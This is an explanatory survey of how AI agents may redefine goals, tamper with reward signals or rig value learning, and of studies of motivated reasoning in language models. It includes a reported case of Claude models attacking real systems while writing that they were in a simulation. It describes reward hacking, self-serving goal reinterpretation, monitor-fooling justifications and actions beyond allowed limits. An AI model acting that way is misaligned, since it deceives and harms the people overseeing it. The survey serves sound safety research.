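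Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all the states.

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. The best map from ten runs gave the results below. The last column shows the results of using the same map for another goal, standing in the second place from the left.

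| New place | Old place it maps to | Utility, if the goal is the right end | Utility, if the goal is the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal this is surely the right answer. But the example is easy, because the agent can see the right end in both models. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the old corridor, where every place returns to itself at least 85 per cent of the time, but the middle place of the new corridor returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time. The old model, translated through these maps, also predicts poorly from that place. If the agent steps right from the middle, the translated model gives a probability of 0.36 to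 the place where the agent ends up and 0.50 to the right end.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. The program also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change could improve, so the result depended on where it started.

The program minimises a quantity that does not include the utility function, so the map depends only on the structure of the two models. This keeps the agent's preferences from biasing the translation of its goal. De Blanc even suggests that designers could translate the goal into every ontology the agent might adopt before they switch it on, which would leave the agent nothing to influence. But the method also counts errors about all states equally, whether or not the goal depends on them, so it can blur the one distinction the goal depends on while getting everything else right. For the goal in the last column, the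 middle place is worth half as much as the right one only because the structure of the corridor does not determine its status.

### The case for letting the goal influence its translation

Suppose a hospital's agent models patients as either "ill" or "recovered". It then learns a new model that tracks separately whether the infection has cleared and whether the fever has gone. In all the old records, the two happened together.

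One argument for letting the goal influence the revision is that the agent would then keep the distinctions on which the goal depends. A smaller model that recorded temperature but not infection would predict the old cases just as well. An agent that chose its ontology only for predictive accuracy and small size would adopt that model and lose the ability to notice an infection without a fever. The experiments on supervision rank support part of this argument, since models kept more of the hidden quantities when training required more independent predictions about them. But those models kept what their designers had chosen as targets. Here the agent would have to know already that "recovered" depends on the infection, and its old ontology never separated infection from fever.

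A second argument is that an agent's predictions get worse if it redefines a concept that many of them rely on. The old model may have predicted that recovered patients seldom infect their families, can return to work and don't relapse. If the agent starts to count everyone without a fever as recovered, all these predictions become less accurate. The argument holds only if the agent uses the same concept for both prediction and reward. The bridge agent kept the old meaning of "sound" for its predictions and attached its reward to a different meaning, so its predictions didn't suffer.

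Shard theory contains the most developed version of the robustness argument. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, explains Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's view that values are influences on decisions, or "shards", that form through reinforcement and become active in particular situations. When someone sees a friend smile, her brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The resulting shard makes her more likely to seek out friends later, which affects what she experiences, which rewards she gets and what she learns.

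Proponents apply this to an artificial agent trained to approach diamonds. The agent first acquires a concept of a diamond by learning to predict its surroundings. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching chairs, sapphires and other shiny things, until the existing concept guides its actions. As its world model becomes more sophisticated, each new reward strengthens the link between the concept and the actions, which leaves stranger concepts little chance to replace it. Eventually the agent can foresee how an experience would change its values. It rejects any plan that would make it care less about diamonds, because it judges the plan by its present values and expects fewer diamonds to result.

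The same reasoning suggests that the agent wouldn't deliberately fool its own diamond detector. Someone who wants to spend time with friends doesn't plan to hallucinate them, because she can predict that her friends wouldn't be there.

One objection is that the concept of a diamond might survive because it predicts well, not because the goal protected it. Critics also expect training to attach value to things that go along with diamonds, such as glitter or being close to a diamond. An agent that then protected its values would be protecting the wrong ones, and its designers would find them harder to correct. A third objection is that an agent with many shards has to settle conflicts between them once it reflects on them, and nothing guarantees that it will settle them in favor of the diamond shard.

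The diamond story is a thought experiment, as its proponents acknowledge. They also leave open what happens when the agent's picture of itself changes. An agent that values being near diamonds and believes it is a robot might discover that it is a program running on many servers. It is unclear what "near" would then mean. The theory gives a reason why an agent would want to keep its goal through an ontological crisis, but no method for working out what the goal refers to afterwards.

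### Two translations that fit equally well

An agent that wants to keep its goal still has to choose a translation when several fit. This happens with the second goal in the corridor if the agent needs a definite answer about the middle place instead of 0.503. The corridor has the same structure seen from either end, so the middle place matches the old second place exactly as well as it matches the old third place. Counting it as the second gives the agent two good places to stand instead of one.

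The hospital's agent has a similar choice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a set of weights that turns one ontology's features into another's, correctly for every course of events. Here the translation would be

recovered = a × (infection cleared) + b × (fever gone)

where each feature is 1 if true and 0 if false. Since the two features always agreed in the old records, any weights that add up to 1 reproduce every past judgement. Only a patient with one feature and not the other could settle the weights, and the old records contain none.

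Now suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each recovered patient. It can give antibiotics, which reduce its reward by 0.3 and clear the infection and the fever together in 90 per cent of patients. Or it can give a drug that reduces its reward by 0.05 and always removes the fever but never clears the infection.

| What "recovered" means | Value of antibiotics | Value of the fever drug |
|---|---|---|
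| Infection cleared | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Fever gone | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Average of the two | 0.60 | 0.45 |

An agent that picks the translation with the highest payoff will decide that "recovered" means "fever gone" and give everybody the fever drug. It earns 0.95 per patient by its own count, but if the designers meant "infection cleared", it has cured nobody. Its world model is as accurate as before, and it can correctly report that its patients are still infected, because it now counts them as recovered whether or not they are infected. The agent has reached a self-serving ontology without ignoring any evidence.

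An agent that gives each translation a probability of 0.5 chooses antibiotics instead. It would also pay up to 0.175 to ask the doctors what they meant, because it could expect an average of 0.775 if it knew. The first agent has no reason to ask. Averaging isn't a complete protection, though, because if antibiotics cost more than 0.45, the averaging agent would also prefer the fever drug. (It would still be willing to pay for an answer first.)

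More experience doesn't help the agent that picks a translation by its payoff. Kumar and Becker's optimistic agent corrects its estimate of a doubtful option by trying it and seeing the result. But the fever drug has the same effects under both translations, so the agent that picks by payoff can't learn from the results of treatment which translation is right.

Even a slight preference for high payoffs is enough to decide a tie. Suppose the agent gives each translation a score of

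w × payoff − misfit

where *w* is the weight on payoff and misfit measures how badly the translation preserves the old model's predictions. A patient who is infected but has no fever breaks one old expectation on either translation, since ill patients used to have fevers and recovered patients used to be free of infection. If the two misfits are equal, any *w* above zero selects "fever gone".

A goal concept connected to many predictions does resist redefinition, but only when those predictions favour one translation over another. Suppose the old model predicted that 30 per cent of ill patients and 2 per cent of recovered ones would infect a relative, and that patients who are infected but have no fever do so 30 per cent of the time. Calling these feverless patients recovered adds a misfit of 0.58 per patient, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. That flattering translation has a payoff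 advantage of 0.35, so it now wins only if *w* is above 1.65. Three independent predictions of the same strength would raise the threshold to about 4.9.

Designers could break ties by simplicity, which doesn't depend on payoff. But according to the discussion around the Alignment Forum post *implications of automated ontology identification*, a faithful translation of human concepts into a very sophisticated model may have to be complicated, so a strong preference for simple translations could rule it out. In the hospital, that preference could favor "fever gone", which takes only a thermometer to check. The post also raises the question of how a limited set of answers to factual questions could supply the information about human values that the translation depends on. The old hospital records don't contain that information, and neither agent can get it by thinking harder.

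### When agents prefer flattering inputs

The agent that picks by payoff changes what its goal refers to. An agent might instead keep its goal and change the inputs it uses to judge whether the goal has been met. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau investigated which kinds of agent would do this, considering four idealised agents with different goals, each able to program a "delusion box" that altered its inputs.

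The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − *r*) to the box existing, where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box. An agent that expects 0.5 needs to be 67 per cent sure, while one that expects 0.9 needs to be 91 per cent sure. The goal-seeking agent wants to reach its goal as soon as possible and recognises success by its observations, so it prefers the box if faking those observations is quicker than achieving the goal. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, each step of delay halves the value of success, so if faking success takes two steps and achieving it takes five, a probability of one in eight that the box exists is enough.

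The third agent wants only to predict its next observation correctly. It also uses the box, because it can program a sequence that is easy to predict. So rewarding an agent for accurate prediction doesn't ensure that it will try to learn about the world if it can control what it has to predict. Only the fourth agent, which wants to gain knowledge, has a reason not to use the box constantly, since it can learn little from its own program.

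Ring and Orseau support these claims with arguments, but not with full proofs or experiments. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. In all four cases, the utility depends on the agent's history of observations rather than on the state of the world.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard removes that feature. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the model. Hibbard gives his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from this belief rather than from what he currently perceives. A film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know they weren't his.

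In one of Hibbard's two formal examples, the agent can observe a switch that is reset at random every four steps. The agent earns 1 whenever its last action matches the switch's current setting. If it watches the switch, it can predict three settings out of four and has to guess the other, so it earns 0.875 on average. If it uses a delusion box to choose its own readings, it loses track of the switch and earns 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. The agent can learn what the box does by turning it on for a step or two and then off again. The reading returns to what it was before, so something other than the reading must have kept the setting.

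Hibbard's example shows that a model-based agent can have a reason to refuse flattering inputs, but it makes refusal easy. The agent gets utility from matching the switch, which is close to a test of prediction. An agent that wanted the switch to be on would value its observations only if they could change its actions. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from observing a completely predictable world.

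The approach also brings back the translation problem. Designers can't refer to parts of a model that the agent hasn't learned yet, so they write a specification, such as "the variable that the agent doesn't observe", and a procedure must match it to the finished model. Hibbard assumes the procedure works, but concedes that a specification may match nothing or several things, and that the match may change as the model improves. For the hospital's agent, "the condition in which the patient has recovered" would match two parts of the new model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that any error in the agent's model becomes an error in its utility function.

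Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't choose to rewrite its own utility function, because it would judge the rewrite by its current function. The proof treats the matching procedure as part of that function, but it doesn't rule out an agent seeking experiences that will lead the procedure to a convenient match.

### Steering the evidence about a goal

The averaging agent in the hospital treats the meaning of "recovered" as something to learn. This is safer than picking a meaning, but it gives the agent a new reason to interfere with its evidence. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a chess program that doesn't know what its designers want. The program assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. A neutral position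 is worth 0 on both. The program learns which function is correct from the rewards it receives.

If the program loses without tampering with its reward sensor, it can expect 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it should aim for the neutral position. But suppose it can also fix the sensor at 1. It then loses on purpose and receives a reward of 1. The first utility function would have produced −1, so the program concludes that the second must be correct and that losing was worth 1. Every step of the calculation follows Bayes' rule, but the result is wrong because the rule treats a reading the program has forged as if it came from the designers.

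Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if, for every state *s* it might lead to and every reward *r*,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

where B is the probability that the program will observe the reward, and C is the probability implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. After a loss, C gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3, but with the sensor fixed at 1, B gives it a probability of 1. The rule therefore forbids this action. It also guarantees that the program can't expect any action to shift its beliefs about its goal in a particular direction, the same balance that stops a correct reasoner from raising her average belief by stopping early.

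The toy world used to test the rule had 20 states, combining five situations with four settings of the reward sensor. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward. The agent restricted by the rule learned accurate beliefs about ten possible utility functions, and under most parameter settings the rule allowed it to choose only states where the sensor reported the true reward.

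The proof and the test both cover an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designers must also find a few states where they are certain the sensor is accurate, so that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree at the start. Two were enough in the toy world. Everitt and Hutter list identifying ontologies among the problems their method hasn't solved. In the hospital example, the rule would stop an agent from forging the doctors' answer about what "recovered" means, provided it had started with unbiased probabilities for the two meanings, but it wouldn't help if the agent had simply picked one.

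The problem can also arise without broken sensors. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces it to a conflict between learning new values and acting on current ones, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent can push it in a chosen direction, and shows that an agent may do so even when this guarantees a loss. Suppose the hospital's agent can ask the doctors a neutral question, or a leading one that always gets the answer "fever gone" but reduces its reward by 0.1 whichever meaning is right. The agent expects 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from the leading question and only 0.775 from the neutral one, so it asks the leading one.

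The paper's strictest remedy is to define the learning process entirely by background facts that the agent can't affect. For example, the agent can't change what the doctors meant when they wrote the old records, but it could influence what they will say tomorrow. According to the paper, this remedy is hard to arrange, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would also have to define the process in advance. If the agent is supposed to learn by asking a parent, they would have to specify what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and a later change of ontology could make those terms unclear too.

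## Looking for motivated reasoning in language models

Real language models face a conflict like that of the imaginary hospital agent when developers reward them for one kind of answer and then give them written instructions that call for another. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs that the model has reinterpreted the instructions to fit the reward.

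"Motivated reasoning" can mean three things here. Suppose training has rewarded a model for recommending that bridges stay open. An engineer reports an alarm, and the model writes that the sensor is probably faulty and the bridge can stay open. This may be a fitted justification, an argument written to support the answer that training rewarded. It may also reflect early commitment, where the model's internal state determined the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. Or it may reflect a changed belief, where training has made the model represent such alarms as less reliable, even when nobody is asking whether to close a bridge.

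A model's preferences bias its picture of the world only if they change what it believes. A model can write a justification to fit the conclusion that an alarm is unreliable while still representing the alarm as reliable, much as a lawyer can argue a case she doubts. A model can also commit to an answer early without having a goal, because it may already know the answer.

### Principles reinterpreted to fit the training

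Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, created this conflict on purpose. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five separate settings. One rewarded complying with harmful requests. The other four rewarded recommending safe options over risky ones, risky over safe, immediate payoffs over delayed ones, or delayed over immediate. They then gave each trained model written principles that called for the opposite behavior and tested it on about 60 new prompts.

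Training took ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the researchers used the highest-scoring ones as examples of what to do and the lowest-scoring ones as examples of what to avoid. Over these rounds, the models followed the contrary principles less and less but kept discussing them. One prompt asked for ways to get illegal drugs without being caught. After one round, the model called the request harmful and planned to explain the dangers of drugs. After four rounds, it reasoned that the request didn't directly violate the principle of harmlessness because it didn't explicitly promote hate or harm towards any individual or group, and it planned an overview of methods.

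In another of their examples, the model describes a guaranteed outcome as the highest payoff. Suppose the choice is between a certain 50 and an even chance of 120 or nothing, and the principles require choosing the highest potential payoff whatever the risk. The risky option has both the higher maximum, 120, and the higher average, 60. The certain 50 is highest only if "payoff" means "payoff one can count on". This is a small redefinition of a goal concept, like the hospital agent's decision that "recovered" means "fever gone", and the model can make it without any false belief about either option. But a self-serving ontology would have to persist, and this redefinition appears in only one written argument.

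To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average score rose steadily over the ten rounds, while fully genuine reasoning and obedience to the principles declined at about the same pace. Scoring such reasoning automatically is difficult, so for the later version of the paper one of the researchers rated 50 responses by hand. These ratings matched the model's exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

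The opposite training runs are good evidence that the reward caused the effect. One model was trained towards safe options and the other towards risky ones, and each gave reasons for not following principles that favoured the opposite choice. A fixed preference in the original model couldn't explain both results.

The prompts probably exaggerated the scores, though. Except in the harmful-request setting, the main prompts first asked the model which option it wanted, then told it to explain how the principles supported that choice. If the two seemed to conflict, it had to explain how the choice actually fulfilled the principles. A model that follows these instructions will write a fitted justification. When stricter prompts told the model simply to apply the principles, it obeyed more often, but in most settings obedience still fell and motivated reasoning still rose over training. Howe and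 Carroll ran each experiment once, on one model.

They also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text doesn't match how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought could accurately record a biased process and still mislead a reader. An untrained copy of Llama, used as a monitor, sometimes recognised a violation from the answer alone but approved it after reading the reasoning. This happened more often as training went on. With Gemini as the monitor, the reasoning was misleading in at most 2 of 60 cases.

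### Whether the written justification affects the answer

A model could fit a justification to an answer it would have given anyway. The preliminary study *Do models say what they learn?* tested this with a model that approved or rejected loans. The researchers told Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether applicants were likely to repay, but rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, its recommendations on 2,000 new applications matched this rule about 99.5 per cent of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason.

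The model's reasoning still changed with nationality. The researchers gave it two descriptions of a 65-year-old man that differed only in his nationality. In both, his yearly expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model called the Canadian's deficit a minor concern but wrote that the American's risk of default was relatively high.

The researchers then took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application but kept the old reasoning, and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85 per cent stayed the same. So the recommendation depended mostly on the written reasoning, and nationality affected it by changing what the model wrote. An auditor can therefore learn from such reasoning, but only by comparing pairs of cases, because each argument looks reasonable by itself.

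The training did not penalise the model for mentioning nationality. The researchers suggest that the model had little chance to learn to mention it, because reinforcement can only strengthen text that the model already sometimes produces, and it hardly ever gave nationality as a reason before training. When they rewarded other rules, such as approving people of a certain age or occupation, the model's tendency to state its real criterion changed only modestly.

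This is evidence of fitted justification, but it doesn't show what the model believes about Canadians. The training labels were its only new information about who deserved a loan. A model that trusted the labels could reasonably have concluded from this bad data that Canadians repay and Americans don't. The researchers didn't ask it about repayment in any other context.

### Answers that probes can detect in advance

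Written reasoning can't show when a model settled on its answer, so some researchers look at internal states. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt marking one option as correct. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers called its reasoning motivated, though they excluded most cases in which the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

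They trained probes on each model's internal state just before it began to reason, to predict whether the hint would change its answer. The probes reached an AUC of 65 to 82 per cent. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen hint-driven case higher than a randomly chosen other case, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On the narrower task of separating hint-driven answers from those that would have matched the hint anyway, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

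Other probes predicted which option the hint had suggested. At the end of the reasoning, they were right more than 86 per cent of the time in Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for guessing. They also did well when the model had rejected the hint, so their accuracy is weak evidence that a model followed the hint rather than just keeping track of it. In one set of Qwen's responses, accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95 per cent near the end, as if the model returned to the hint when it was about to answer.

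A model can follow a hint without being biased. Suppose it gives option A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and C and D 0.1 each. An expert who picks the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and each wrong one 10 per cent of the time, then suggests B. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of B rises to 0.21/0.28 = 0.75, so a reasoner with no stake in the answer should switch to B. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggested every option in turn, so their hints were uninformative, but a model that saw one prompt at a time couldn't know this. They use "motivated reasoning" to mean a failure to acknowledge an influence, and nobody has shown that a preference caused this failure. They also didn't test whether the states their probes detected caused the answers.

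Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested for causes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions of four kinds, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Their probe was the difference between a model's average internal state before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted the answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 for judgements about anachronisms and social behaviour, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on deduction, which suggests that the models were working out some of those answers as they wrote.

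The researchers then added this difference to the model's internal state while it reasoned, to push it towards the wrong answer. This often changed the answer, and more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction did. Some chains of thought stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow, and others made up a premise. One model, pushed towards "yes", wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Without the push, it had started from a true premise and answered correctly.

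This is the best evidence here that an internal leaning towards an answer can produce the reasons for it. But the leaning came from the researchers, not from a goal. A model's early answer also isn't always final. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. In a test on a reasoning model, pushing its internal state rarely changed the answer.

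Models can also commit early to actions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a reasoning model's internal state whether it would use a tool, sometimes before the model had written anything. Changing that state reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its chain of thought.

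### Political personas

Another way to give a model a motive is to assign it an identity. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) told eight models to adopt eight personas that varied in four political and social attributes. The models had to tell true headlines from misinformation and evaluate numerical scientific evidence, two tasks from research on people.

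Giving the models personas made them up to 9 per cent worse at telling true headlines from false ones. When models with political personas evaluated evidence on gun control, they were up to 90 per cent more likely to be right if the correct answer suited the persona's politics. A 90 per cent increase would, for example, raise a model's score from 40 correct answers in 100 to 76. Prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed.

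The gun-control result looks like the human bias that Kunda described, but we should also expect it from a model that is playing a partisan accurately. Assigning a persona is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, and a debiasing prompt contradicts part of that instruction. The experiment measures the model's answers, which could change without any change in what the model represents as true.

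The bias mostly seems to disappear when models aren't given a persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models from five families and found that the models didn't reproduce the human pattern. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had models judge evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. By default, the larger models changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, although the match was only moderate.

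Given an equation for biased updating, the larger models could also imitate that. The rule that Cheng and colleagues call motivated updating mixes the correct answer with the prior:

reported belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

If χ is 0.4 and the evidence should raise the probability of guilt from 0.5 to 0.8, the model should report 0.68. This rule favours the reasoner's prior belief whether or not that belief is welcome, so it isn't preference-driven bias in the sense used here. The experiment does show that a model can produce biased judgements on request, which is a reason not to treat a persona's answers as the model's own beliefs.

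### Skipped safety checks

More recent tests look at what models do before they have the evidence. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models to decide whether to launch systems in areas such as healthcare and fraud detection. They could first inspect a safety report, though doing so sometimes carried a penalty. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150 and a cancelled launch earned nothing. If models avoid inconvenient knowledge, they should inspect less when finding a problem would oblige them to fix it.

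In a set of 50 scenarios, the models inspected the evidence this often:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty to fix problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, duty to fix problems and possible cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

The models mainly avoided losing points. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 inspected free evidence 86 per cent of the time and Sonnet 96 per cent. Only o3 showed much sign of avoiding the duty itself. Removing the duty changed its decision in 64 per cent of a selected group of cases in which it had skipped the check.

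Their explanations were less reliable than their choices suggest. If every undetected problem causes a failure, and the model cancels whenever it finds one, an inspection is worth

150p − cost

where *p* is the probability of a problem. With a cost of 30, inspecting loses 15 points on average when *p* is 10 per cent and gains 75 when *p* is 70 per cent. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the models' reasons for inspecting appealed to expected value. Yet across the main test, raising *p* from 10 to 70 per cent increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the possible problem had a much larger effect.

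An automatic judge classified 98 to 99 per cent of the models' reasons for going ahead after an inspection as rationalisation. But the models almost never went ahead unless the inspection had found something negligible, and in those cases going ahead seems to be the right decision. The high percentage may therefore reflect the judge's categories more than the models' reasoning.

### A model that called the internet a simulation

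In the most serious case, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that several of its Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

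Anthropic initially concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that claim and described the models' reasoning as biased. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the fresh copies hadn't read the instructions. Suppose each output is nine times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. A copy that starts at 50 per cent should become 90 per cent confident that the system is real, while an unbiased model whose instructions have left it only 5 per cent confident should rise to 32 per cent. But the lower starting point can explain the model's doubt only briefly. A second independent output of the same strength should take it to 81 per cent,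 and the test runs went on for 10 hours or more.

Anthropic also edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, and reran the model from that point. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In several places it had written that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. If a sincere belief in the simulation had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have changed the model's actions more. Its statements about the simulation look more like justifications fitted to the attack than a change in what it believed, and Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state weakly supported this interpretation.

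An unreleased research model behaved differently. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly decided it was a full replica. It stopped the attack when it eventually realised its mistake. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on, so stopping may have been luck.

The cause is also uncertain. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but unlike in Howe and Carroll's experiment, it didn't become more common as training went on. The results may differ because Howe and Carroll's rewards conflicted directly with the later instructions. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

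### Testing for a change in stored knowledge

None of these studies shows a goal changing a model's stored knowledge of the world. Howe and Carroll, the loan study, and Dash and colleagues measured what models wrote or answered. Mirtaheri and Belkin, Cox and colleagues, and Esakkiraja and colleagues measured internal states that preceded an answer or action, but didn't check whether a reward had altered the stored knowledge behind it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human ratings leads models to make statements with less regard for the truth, which can happen without any change in what they know.

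The nearest result concerns beliefs about the self. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to play an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, some of which learned to react as if they were worthless. These models still tended to choose the belief that they were worthless when the researchers removed the role or replaced it with a standard assistant's instructions. They were also less likely to state a need of their own, and more likely to give up after being told an answer was wrong. Training on one kind of text can therefore change what a model expresses in other contexts. But the models learned from examples of reactions, and no reward made the belief useful to them.

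A direct test would need a fact the model already knows and a reward that gives it a motive to believe the opposite. Suppose a model knows that sealant A outlasts sealant B. Researchers could reward one copy for recommending A and another for recommending B. They would tell both that the reward is a sales commission, because the model might otherwise reasonably treat it as evidence about which sealant is better. They would then ask both copies about durability in situations where neither answer earns a commission, such as an exam question, a repair schedule or a forecast scored for accuracy.

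*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers a way to interpret the results. Smolin and Wilder infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find this works well for highly capable models. If the copy rewarded for selling B now rated B as more durable in every situation, and one degree of belief predicted all its answers, the reward would have changed its belief. If it favoured B only in sales recommendations, it would have learned to write justifications to fit its recommendations.

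The researchers should also train a third copy to recommend B without writing any reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes every part of a rewarded response more likely, including any false claims in the reasoning, so a model rewarded for writing "B lasts longer" might repeat that claim elsewhere. If only the copy that wrote its reasoning changed its answers about durability, its own justifications would be the likely cause.

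## Safeguards and how to audit them

Testing a model's stored knowledge can reveal a change in its beliefs only after training has caused it. Designers can also try to prevent the change by letting the agent's goals determine which questions it investigates, but not what it concludes. Physicists' hopes and expectations can bias their conclusions in a similar way, and one of their solutions can be used with artificial agents.

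### Fixing the method before seeing the result

A physicist who measures a particle's lifetime has to decide which events to count, and several cut-offs may be equally defensible. Roodman points out in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that the result changes slightly with the cut-off, so a physicist who can see the result while choosing may drift towards a cut-off that gives the value she expects. She may also stop checking for mistakes too soon. According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, experimenters whose results disagree with accepted theory look for mistakes until the disagreement goes away, then stop, although other mistakes may remain.

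Blind analysis hides the result until the method is final. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which he could calculate only if he knew a certain angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to pick an angle near 340 degrees, and didn't measure it accurately until he was ready to publish. Physicists searching for a rare event hide the region of the data where it would appear, and choose their selection rules using the rest. For precise measurements, a computer can display only

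hidden value = ± result + C

where the sign and the constant C are random and secret.

For the bridge agent, hiding the sign of the results would matter more than adding a hidden constant. Suppose five reasonable ways of cleaning its sensor data put the share of sound bridges at 84, 86, 87, 88 and 90 per cent. If the computer adds 30 to each figure, the agent can still pick the most flattering one. If the computer may also have reversed the signs, the agent can't tell whether the largest number is the best result or the worst. It could find out by removing a bridge it knows is damaged from the data and seeing which way the number moves, so designers would have to limit which analyses it can rerun.

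*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) notes that blind analysis usually takes longer. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that it also hinders the search for errors and can hide unexpected events. The KTeV experiment, for example, had to reveal its secret sign early to evaluate its errors properly. Golub also cites a physicist who was so busy reducing background noise that he missed a particle decay he could have seen on the first day. But he was reducing the noise because an earlier experiment had suggested the decay was about a hundred times rarer than it is, so his expectation was at least as much to blame as the blinding.

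Golub doubts that physicists need the protection of blind analysis, since the best-known shifts in measured values coincided with better techniques. Roodman's evidence of bias is suggestive but not conclusive. In one case, measurements of a ratio of particle lifetimes agreed so closely that chance would produce this only 1.5 per cent of the time. In another, a group claimed to have found free quarks after correcting its raw data and choosing which runs to accept. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the group try blind analysis. It published no further results on free quarks.

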